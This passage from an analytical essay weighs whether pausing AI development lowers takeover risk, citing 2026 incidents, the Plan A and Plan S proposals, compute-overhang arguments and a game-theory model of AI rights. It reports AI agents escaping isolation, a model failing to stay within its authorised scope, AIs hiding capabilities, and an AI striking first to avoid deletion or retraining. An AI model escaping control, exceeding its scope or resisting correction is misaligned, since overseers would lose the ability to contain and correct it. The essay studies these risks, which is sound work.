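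Journalists who covered the restart in late October reported no new escape, but it was too early for this to mean much. About 75 days passed between the start of the message board in July and the escape in September. If serious incidents happened at random, once every 75 days on average, the chance of none in the first 22 days after 1 October would be about 75%, even if the pause had achieved nothing. Two incidents are far too few to estimate a rate, and companies may not discover or disclose an incident until months later.

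The repairs also dealt mostly with what a model can reach and how quickly people notice a problem. They reduce a model's opportunity to attempt a takeover and strengthen defence against one, but do much less about motive. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it depends heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. A more capable model might find flaws that the September agents missed, so the benefit of these repairs could shrink as soon as capability growth resumes.

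### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also delayed a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI did not publicly set a release date or a test the model must pass before release.

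*Path to Astra* called the original Astra OpenAI's most aligned model to date. If the reports about its successor are right, good behaviour in one version did not reliably carry over to the next, even though OpenAI trained both within months of each other. This is a small warning about the plan to solve alignment on existing models during a pause and then apply the solution to more powerful ones. But OpenAI's safety tests caught the problem before the public had access.

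A delayed release resembles the short pause in Bostrom's model, but OpenAI's experience counts against his assumption that a system is harmless until launch. An unreleased AI model did most of the hacking in July, and another research model escaped in September. To prevent a takeover by such a model, a company would have to restrict the model's training and internal use as well as its release.

### How readily companies stop

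All these halts were voluntary, and they were cheap compared with a long pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays to research presumably cost much more, though OpenAI said only that the cost was great. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

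In February, Anthropic had moved the other way by dropping a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In August, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training that same summer, even without the promise.

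The new condition matters most for long pauses, the kind that might affect takeover risk. A company can pause training on some of its models for a few weeks without falling far behind, but a two-year pause could erase any lead it has. Under the February policy, Anthropic would not have to begin such a pause without a significant lead. Anthropic says it would welcome a verifiable agreement across the industry. None of the halts of 2026 lasted long enough to test whether a company would stay paused while a competitor overtook it.

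## Could a pause be enforced for long enough?

Like a company, a country that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but no other country had to, the paper estimates that the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. On these figures, even Greenblatt's two-year pause would need both countries to take part, and a pause of several decades would need nearly every country.

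Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress. A Chinese company might reach the American level in six months by copying what American companies had already done, and then need much longer to get past it. But American companies would probably press their government to let them resume as soon as they lost their lead.

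### Chips and ideas

AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Chips are easier to police than algorithms, which researchers can memorise and take elsewhere. Few companies design chips, few factories can make them, and most of them are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

Under a draft agreement by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using today's models, but the halt on new ones might last decades.

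The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because no one knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous AI. But a low limit is harder to enforce. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month, and a thousand chips are far easier to hide than a large data centre. Inspectors would look for them using sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and visits at short notice.

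The agreement would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement gives up useful AI and the United States' lead, may expose secrets, and creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe.

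### The terms of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a US-China deal that would let AI continue to improve, but slowly. In the scenario, a US president decides in 2028 or 2029 that the race has become too dangerous and proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts partly because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal must work even if each side expects the other to cheat.

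The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling the few chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. They then trace existing chips and move them to declared data centres, where each side can station auditors and monitoring equipment. Each government regulates its own companies, and other countries follow the same rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

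After a temporary shutdown, the two countries set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together from the early 2030s. Companies continue to train and sell models under that ceiling. Around 2035 they stop at AIs that match the best human experts, and for about five years those AIs work on alignment and other problems. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved by then.

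AI companies would have to publish their research, including how they train models. They could keep secret the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and how customers use the models. Publication would expose hidden dangers and help companies and countries that are behind to catch up. The authors want them to catch up because they fear that a few companies could otherwise gain too much power. Some critics would prefer that only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, since two careful laboratories are easier to watch than dozens. The authors are relying on the common ceiling to stop less careful laboratories from going further.

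According to 80,000 Hours, the monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to get ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by a developer of such tools, reports that they are still being built and that governments and companies need to say which claims they most want to check. Some tools would confirm that training used the agreed code and data, and others would measure electricity use or prove that a model had been erased. Inspectors could make these checks without seeing the weights or private data.

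The plan also needs a way to punish a government that openly leaves the deal. Each side could destroy the other's new computing power, either with a remote kill switch or because the data centres would be in third countries within its reach. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal, so neither could use the chips built during the slowdown to race ahead.

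Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that rival states, without a treaty, deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Plan A makes the threat part of an agreement and tries to ensure that nobody dies if a government carries it out. The threat seems credible at first, when people depend little on the new data centres. But by the mid-2030s, AIs would be doing most of the work in the economy, and an American president might hesitate to destroy a rival's data centres knowing that the rival would destroy America's.

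The pause must also hold against the AIs themselves, because there would be millions or billions of them by 2035 and researchers might not have aligned them fully. Plan A relies on locking them in. Connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's agents got past their isolation in July 2026 and again in September, which is a reason to doubt these controls, though Plan A's designers would have several more years to do better. When a sceptic raised the problem under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author replied that the world should pause at a lower level if such controls cannot hold expert-level AIs.

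### Covert projects

Plan A estimates that the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. If a government hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, Plan A calculates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A gives this as one reason to finish within a decade or so.

A reader of the announcement doubted that a secret project would need over ten years to reach superintelligence, since the leading companies in the scenario are only about a year away from it when the deal begins. The authors replied that the project would have very few chips. They assume a covert Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of those 200 million are used for AI research, so the project has 0.5% as much computing power as all open research. If progress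 were simply proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to do a year's work. In practice it would be much faster because it could read everything the open projects published, which is partly why the authors want most progress to come from adding chips.

The project's chips may also wear out. One commenter believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that lasts more than ten years would have to replace all its chips at least once while inspectors watch the factories.

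The authors estimate that a covert project in this scenario would have under a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and conclude that it would not be worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because a deal that slows America already benefits China, whatever happens to the secret project. That gives China a motive to sign the deal and cheat, but it doesn't improve the project's chances. Takeover risk depends on whether the project would ever build an AI capable of seizing power, and a government with 0.5% of the computing power may collapse or change its mind long before that happens.

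The 10% estimate could still be too low, because a cheat may not need hidden chips. Another reader pointed out that the plan concedes in a footnote that a defector could disguise forbidden research as permitted work in a monitored data centre. The reader noted that the plan sets precise targets for how much computing power inspectors should be able to verify, but none for how much disguised research they could miss. Research hidden on declared chips could use far more computing power than 500,000 H100s, so this gap seems more worrying than smuggling.

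### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker every year, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be much more capable than one trained with that amount today.

How long the limit would work depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs and how quickly that amount falls. Nobody knows either number. Suppose research at full speed halves the required computing power every year. The table shows how long it would take before someone could train a dangerous AI without exceeding 10^24 FLOP.

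| FLOP needed with today's methods | Research at full speed | At half speed | At a tenth of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| 10^28 | 13 years | 27 years | 133 years |

Slowing research tenfold would therefore extend the pause far more than a hundredfold error about the required computing power would shorten it. A limit on computing power may slow research, since many ideas can only be tested properly in large experiments. One reader of the announcement claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, and if a limit stopped all of that progress, the last column would apply. A commenter on Zvi's post about Plan A similarly argued that sudden breakthroughs needing much less computing power than frontier models have been rare.

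Others expect a breakthrough that would let modest hardware run a superhuman AI. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little, and verification would fail too, because thousands of universities and companies would have enough chips. Past breakthroughs have been rare, which gives some reason to expect none during a two-year pause, but much less reason to expect none during a thirty-year one. Researchers might also use new methods to improve models that anyone can already download, some of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The calculation above leaves out this possibility, so it may be too optimistic.

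Plan A proposes that algorithms improve slowly while the number of chips grows. Although more chips make AI more powerful, the plan favours them because a government can destroy a data centre if the deal fails, but it cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Compulsory publication is meant to discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, because competitors could copy any discovery immediately. One of the plan's authors has since conceded on a podcast that publication would not discourage companies enough, and that most of the slowdown in algorithms must come from regulation.

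Another commenter instead proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips without directly trying to stop research on algorithms. He guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The main advantage of this approach is that officials would only have to count chips.

### Disputes over banned research

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, says that Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, and that an international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal in the AI Futures Project's scenario has no procedures for making such decisions.

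In another critic's hypothetical scenario, an Indian company publishes a method that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use. India's lenient regulator approves it, though some academics think the method has also made the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and is busy with complaints about a European AI that is biased against minorities and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that AIs trained this way may be more likely to scheme against their developers, and the president must decide whether to risk a diplomatic crisis over an ambiguous test score. The critic doubted that regulation like this could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and expected it to benefit the companies most willing to bend the rules.

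*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether AI work was harmless or dangerous. A strict rule would prevent some useful safety research, because methods that make an AI follow instructions more reliably often make it more capable too, while a lenient rule would let capability research continue under another name. Greenblatt's version of a pause partly avoids this problem because it limits only how capable an AI may be. Officials would then judge finished models, which is easier than judging ideas, though a deceptive AI might hide how capable it was.

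### Surveillance and secrecy

Stopping AI research would require intrusive measures. One commenter wanted governments to dissolve the AI companies, make it illegal to fund or train AI researchers, and punish people who shared discoveries. He pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. One Plan A author replied that such restrictions would do the usual harm of limiting speech and also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. He was still open to them if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm.

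Secrecy has another weakness. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, either could use it without the other finding out. The deal would then depend on both governments being too afraid of the AI to run it. Publication at least gives each side a rough idea of what the other could build.

Plan A would intrude less on ordinary people, because monitoring would focus on research data centres and chip factories, and customers' conversations would remain private. But Alexander admits that entirely stopping improvements in hardware and algorithms might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so he would prefer to finish within a couple of decades.

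### Plan S

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, in which the major countries shut down AI research for an unspecified time. Research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and AI progress slows at least tenfold. Barnett and his colleagues would object to the comparison, since they think countries leave cloning alone only because it offers no quick competitive advantage. *AI 2040* calls Plan S a serious proposal that may even be better than its own Plan A. The main concern it raises is that the shutdown would eventually break down and the world would have gained little from the wait.

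One commenter suggested making a shutdown last by destroying many of the chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines that print their circuits. He thought that even if every country then resumed at full speed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Another commenter cited press reports that China had been trying for years to build the most advanced of these machines and hoped for working chips by 2028. That suggests rebuilding could plausibly take ten years.

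The authors thought this version might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips might win if the rest of the world had given up AI, even though it would confer little advantage if AI were widespread. The commenter replied that both governments would by then fear AI too much to try. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it if it was discovered.

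He also argued that in Plan A, a superior AI built in secret could try to seize an economy already full of robots and drones. After a shutdown, it would have to build its own forces, and people would probably notice. Plan S therefore seems better at denying AIs the means to use violence for as long as it lasts. Plan A gives researchers much better AIs to study and work with, which matters more if alignment is hard but solvable in about ten years.

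Either plan would hurt the stock market. The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large as the one from destroying the chip industry, because investors wouldn't know whether governments would let development resume. Politicians would face that crash immediately, while any reduction in takeover risk would come years later and be hard to prove.

### The chances of a deal and of its lasting

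Friedman says in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual Plan A authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, slightly less than the team's 5–20%. Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, reports that he has already changed his own estimate.

Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the deal, once signed, would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual chance of failure were constant, it would be a little over 6%, and the deal would have an 88% chance of surviving two years, 72% of surviving five, 52% of surviving ten and 14% of surviving thirty. This is encouraging for Greenblatt's pause, which needs two years, but not for people who think alignment will take decades. Given the estimated 5–20% chance of a deal, the chance that one is signed and lasts ten years is about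 3–10%.

Astral Codex Ten points out that the arms control treaties START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI deal could be harder to maintain because the technology would keep changing while the treaty stayed the same. A failed deal could also be worse than no deal if the chips and algorithms accumulated under it made the next race faster.

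Friedman mainly criticizes the plan's proponents for assuming the political change it depends on. They largely admit this. Axios' *First look* listed a gridlocked Congress, an administration only recently persuaded that AI safety matters, and tensions with China among the plan's obstacles. Kokotajlo answered that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

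China's motives are also less clear than the scenario suggests. A reader of the announcement complained that it analyses the president, Congress and American companies separately but treats China as a single actor. A deal that enriches ordinary Chinese people might weaken the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replied that those leaders would be in more danger if the United States built superintelligence first. But the leaders may not see it that way if they regard AI as just another important economic and military technology.

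In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants the government to track where American companies sell their chips, so that the chips are easier to find later. Both measures would help with any of the agreements described here. IFP presents the dialogue as a way to keep cooperation possible, but the same list of recommendations includes building enough data centres and power plants to keep the United States ahead.

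## Could a pause make a later takeover more likely?

A pause that collapses could leave people in more danger than if they had never paused. *AI 2040* gives its own deal only about an even chance of lasting ten years. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, so whoever resumed the race would have far more computing power than anyone had when the deal began.

### How a compute overhang builds up

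AI capability and computing power usually grow together because developers use new chips soon after they get them. During a pause on training more capable models, companies keep designing and making better chips, but developers are not allowed to use them to train better AI. When the pause ends, developers can skip several sizes of training run and start with the largest one their new chips allow. Capabilities that would otherwise have taken years to develop may then arrive within months.

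In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, but only about 74% during a two-year pause like Greenblatt's. However, developers would also own more chips by the end of those two years. In *AI 2040*, the world's total computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, or 25-fold in two years.

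Cheaper chips would improve AI somewhat even during the pause, because they would make it affordable to let existing models try many ideas and check their own work, which improves their results. The jump in capabilities when the pause ends would then be a little smaller.

A jump in capability would affect several of the conditions for a takeover by force. When each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use well-tested AIs to help check the new one, and an AI with bad motives may reveal them while it is still too weak to win. After a large jump, the new AI might be much smarter than its developers and all the AIs they trust, and far ahead of the AIs that defend computer networks and weapons.

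AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes one of the main disagreements as how much better it is for two years' worth of AI progress to be spread over two years than to arrive all at once after a two-year pause. The pause would give researchers two extra years with today's AIs, but they would lose the chance to study the ones in between. A pause is therefore worth more if what researchers learn from today's AIs also applies to much stronger ones.

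Governments could lift the restrictions gradually. Belrose thinks this would only partly help, because the computing power that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Another participant in the 2023 debate agreed that removing all limits at once would make a fast takeoff more likely, but objected that nobody was proposing that. The objection is fair for a pause that ends as planned, but if a pause collapses, nobody can control how quickly the limits disappear.

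### Evidence from other technologies

For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for similar jumps, in which an outside event such as a war or a ban stopped progress and the technology then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War approached and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers used them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend.

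The capacity of optical cables followed the expected pattern more closely, pausing and then quickly returning to the old trend. But that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once instead of the usual one.

Heninger suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, biologists halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. And because AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, a pause would also slow progress in chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes a similar case and adds that a sharp jump would be more plausible if a pause held back only one of the things AI progress needs.

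These reasons apply best to an early ban on most AI work. One commenter objected that existing models are already so useful that companies would keep buying chips to run them. Companies could do that under Greenblatt's pause, which lets them keep deploying AI. *AI 2040* goes further and calls for the number of chips to grow. Heninger's search also doesn't show how often a jump follows when an outside event stops progress and the restriction then disappears completely. And none of the technologies he studied could do its own research, as AI might after a late pause. His evidence makes a jump after a short, early halt look unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about the collapse of a deal made just before AIs can automate AI R&D.

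### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought worries about that collapse. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the deal in *AI 2040* to halting a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The deal holds back AI software from about 2030, when an intelligence explosion is close, while the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

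The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast as in 2030 and would take less than a day.

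Software would accumulate too. Companies would have published even the forbidden algorithms, so anyone who broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each might fear that another would start one in secret and win within a week, which would give it a reason to start first.

This objection matters little to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming and has a 99% chance of killing everyone, because a faster one could hardly be worse. It matters far more to someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect no explosion. They may think that AIs doing AI research will have too few chips for their experiments, which would keep progress gradual. Ten thousand times as many chips could end that shortage, in which case the collapse of the deal would start an explosion that would not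 otherwise have happened.

Belrose comes close to this description. In the discussion of her essay, she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, and she thinks almost all of it comes from fast takeoffs. Barnett may come close too, if Greenblatt is right that Barnett considers a fast takeoff unlikely.

### Speed and knowledge

Davidson's figures for speed are probably too high. One commenter pointed out that researchers must wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment, however many chips they have. Suppose such waiting makes up a tenth of a year-long explosion. Making everything else 25 times as fast would shorten the explosion to about 50 days, and making it 600 times as fast would shorten it only to about 37. Davidson already allows for some of these delays by assuming that ten times the computing power gives only five times the speed, but also assumes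 that the delays get no worse as computing power grows 10,000-fold. Still, 37 days would leave people very little time to notice a problem and correct it.

A reviewer of *AI 2040* questioned whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is the main danger. The reviewer thinks the risk depends more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins, and expects that understanding to grow while the deal lasts. People and AIs would also have some control over its speed. If the reviewer is right, a two-week explosion in 2033 could be safer than a year-long one in 2030.

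This is plausible if three years of research produce methods that keep working on much more capable AIs. If researchers have to adjust their methods for each new generation, a two-week explosion would leave them almost no time. Those who break the deal may also fail to use what researchers have learned, because they will be in a hurry and the best methods may make AI more expensive to run.

### The threat to destroy computing power

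One author of the AI Futures Project's plan accepts that if the deal broke down, a return to racing with all the extra chips could easily be riskier than no slowdown at all. Zvi also thinks a breakdown could be quite bad. The project's answer is the threat, built into the deal, that each side's new data centres would be destroyed. The author hopes this would remove the chips without a war, because each country would destroy its own data centres as it left instead of trying to defend them so close to its rival.

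Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy the data centres of a country that broke the deal would work. If an intelligence explosion lasted only days, inspectors would have to detect it almost immediately, and any delay in responding could be fatal. The country could also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres, then rebuild with a head start. A third power would complicate the threat further. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

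He worries most that governments would not carry out the threat, for fear of losing their own data centres in return. That fear, which prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here protect the country that broke the deal. China would also lose more than the United States. Each country would keep some chips in reserve, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To stop the other side from rebuilding quickly, each government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

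To keep a pause from collapsing, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the response faster and the threat more credible, but it might also create a new path to takeover, because it would put AIs in charge of weapons that could destroy most of the world economy. A misaligned AI in that role would already have much of the access it needed to seize power by force. Other AIs could try to trigger an attack by faking a violation.

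### Limiting chips as well

A simpler remedy is to stop chips from accumulating during the pause. Davidson proposes a ban on new computing power and new chip factories, while developers slowly improve the software. If the pause then collapsed, there would be no extra chips to make an intelligence explosion faster than one today, although better algorithms could still speed it up.

The main drawback of limiting chips is that AI progress would then depend more on better software, which is probably more dangerous than progress from more chips. Developers with few chips may have to use smaller models that reason in internal signals nobody can read, instead of large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read and check for bad intentions. Better software is also more likely to leak to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting chips,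 because governments could easily allow more later. If they built up chips first and the threat to destroy them didn't work, they would have to persuade companies to give up hugely valuable data centres and factories.

The campaign group PauseAI also wants to limit improvements in computing. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* adds that development should not resume until people know how to build safe AI, so any extra computing power would be harmless when the pause ended. That answer works only if governments keep the pause in place until then. Belrose thinks governments would probably leave hardware research alone, because the same chips have many other uses, from consumer electronics to science. AI chips may have become easier to restrict separately since she wrote that in 2023, but their makers have also become richer and better able to resist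 restrictions.

### Political will, leads and armies

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. Some, such as a recession or a permanent ban on useful AI, would be harmful without making it much easier for AIs to take power. Others could plausibly raise the risk of a takeover.

Governments might pause too early. If nothing frightening had happened, people might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20% without a pause, a late pause would halve it, and there is a 50% chance governments will agree to one. The expected risk is then 15%. If an early pause cut the risk by a tenth but reduced the chance of a late one to 20%, the expected risk would be about 16%, which is higher than without the early pause.

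PauseAI thinks pausing too late is a more likely mistake than pausing too early. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and companies with more money at stake will lobby harder against it. The group follows computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to prepare for the shortest deadline when the real one is uncertain. An early pause might also make a later one easier, since inspectors would already be in place. OpenAI was willing to pause a second time within about two months, which suggests that short pauses don't necessarily make people less willing to pause again, although a company can change course more easily than a parliament.

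A careful developer could also lose its lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for its own late pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A longer pause that binds only careful developers would use up their lead too soon. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, whose governments would see a chance to leap ahead.

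Even a pause that binds everyone can shrink the leading country's lead. In *AI 2040*, China nearly catches up with the United States in chips and gains access to the same algorithms. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, neither would be far enough ahead to slow down safely. Davidson fears that China might win the resulting race and establish a global dictatorship, but he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of a Chinese victory.

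A pause could most directly raise the risk of a violent takeover by shifting AI development toward military uses. If governments paused civilian AI but exempted national security, Bostrom expects more work on destructive uses, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. A misaligned AI in office software would still have to gain access to weapons, whereas one that a government had trained to run weapons might already have it. The campaign for a pause could add to this danger by convincing governments that AI is strategically important. An international agreement would avoid the problem if it covered military projects and inspectors could check them, but armed forces are likely to be the most reluctant to admit inspectors.

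A campaign for a pause could also do damage without achieving one. AI companies might unite against it, play down the risks, and give safety researchers less money and influence. Bostrom accepts that a campaign could instead lead companies or governments to fund more safety work as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

### When a pause that may collapse is worthwhile

Suppose the risk of takeover is 20% without a pause, 10% with a pause that holds and 25% with one that collapses. If *h* is the probability that the pause holds, the expected risk in per cent is:

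10*h* + 25(1 − *h*) = 25 − 15*h*

The pause lowers the risk of takeover below the 20% expected without it only if *h*, the probability that the pause holds, is more than one third. The pause adds five percentage points of risk if it collapses and removes ten if it holds, so it has to be more than half as likely to hold as to collapse.

With a 52% chance of lasting ten years, the *AI 2040* deal would lower the expected risk from 20% to about 17%. That reduction is little more than a quarter of what a deal certain to hold would achieve. If a two-year pause halved the risk when it held, as in Greenblatt's more optimistic estimate, and had an 88% chance of holding, it would lower the expected risk to about 12%.

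The next table shows how the required chance of holding changes with other assumptions.

| Risk without a pause | Risk if it holds | Risk if it collapses | Chance of holding must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 18% | 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% | 17% |
| 4% | 2% | 25% | 91% |

Davidson's objection is strong for people who start from a low risk, as the last row shows. If the pause collapsing would cause a fast explosion with a 25% chance of takeover, someone who starts from a 4% risk should support the pause only if it is almost certain to hold.

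Supporters and critics of pausing disagree about all four inputs. Barnett doubts that safety research would achieve much in the extra time, so he would put the risk after a successful pause close to the risk without one. Heninger's evidence suggests that progress after a pause would be no faster than before. If so, the risk after a collapse might be no higher than 20%, and a pause could not backfire through an overhang, however likely it was to collapse. Davidson expects a much higher risk after a collapse, and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that the threat to destroy computing power would prevent a collapse.

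A longer pause gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also gives the agreement more time to collapse and, unless governments limit production, lets more chips accumulate. One *AI 2040* author nevertheless expects even a crude ten-year cap on computing power to help, and puts the chance of a great future at 50% with the cap and 20% with no slowdown. Someone who already expects a good outcome without a pause would have much less to gain from such a cap and much more to lose if it failed.

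## Would legal rights or deals give AIs less reason to use force?

Another approach is to try to give AIs a reason not to attack, without slowing development. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Their argument requires only that AIs pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they be conscious or deserve rights.

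They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a war. People can control much weaker AIs without granting them anything, and much stronger ones might have no reason to bargain.

### Why each side might strike first

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. Suppose its goals overlap 40% with the company's, and a replacement's would overlap 80%. The company would want to delete or retrain the first AI, and the government would take the company's side if the AI resisted. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first. If it disabled only the company, other humans would retaliate, so it would have to leave humans permanently unable to respond. Humans, who also face retaliation, have the same reason to make sure a dangerous AI cannot recover.

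Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted would be no worse off if the threat were carried out.

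The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The game assumes that a successful attacker gains the resources its opponent would have used, and that attacking is better than having to defend. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Better defences could therefore change the payoffs without giving AIs any new rights. The game also assumes that AIs object to retraining. An AI that doesn't mind having its goals changed has no reason to strike first, and producing such AIs is one aim of alignment research.

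### Why protection from harm is not enough

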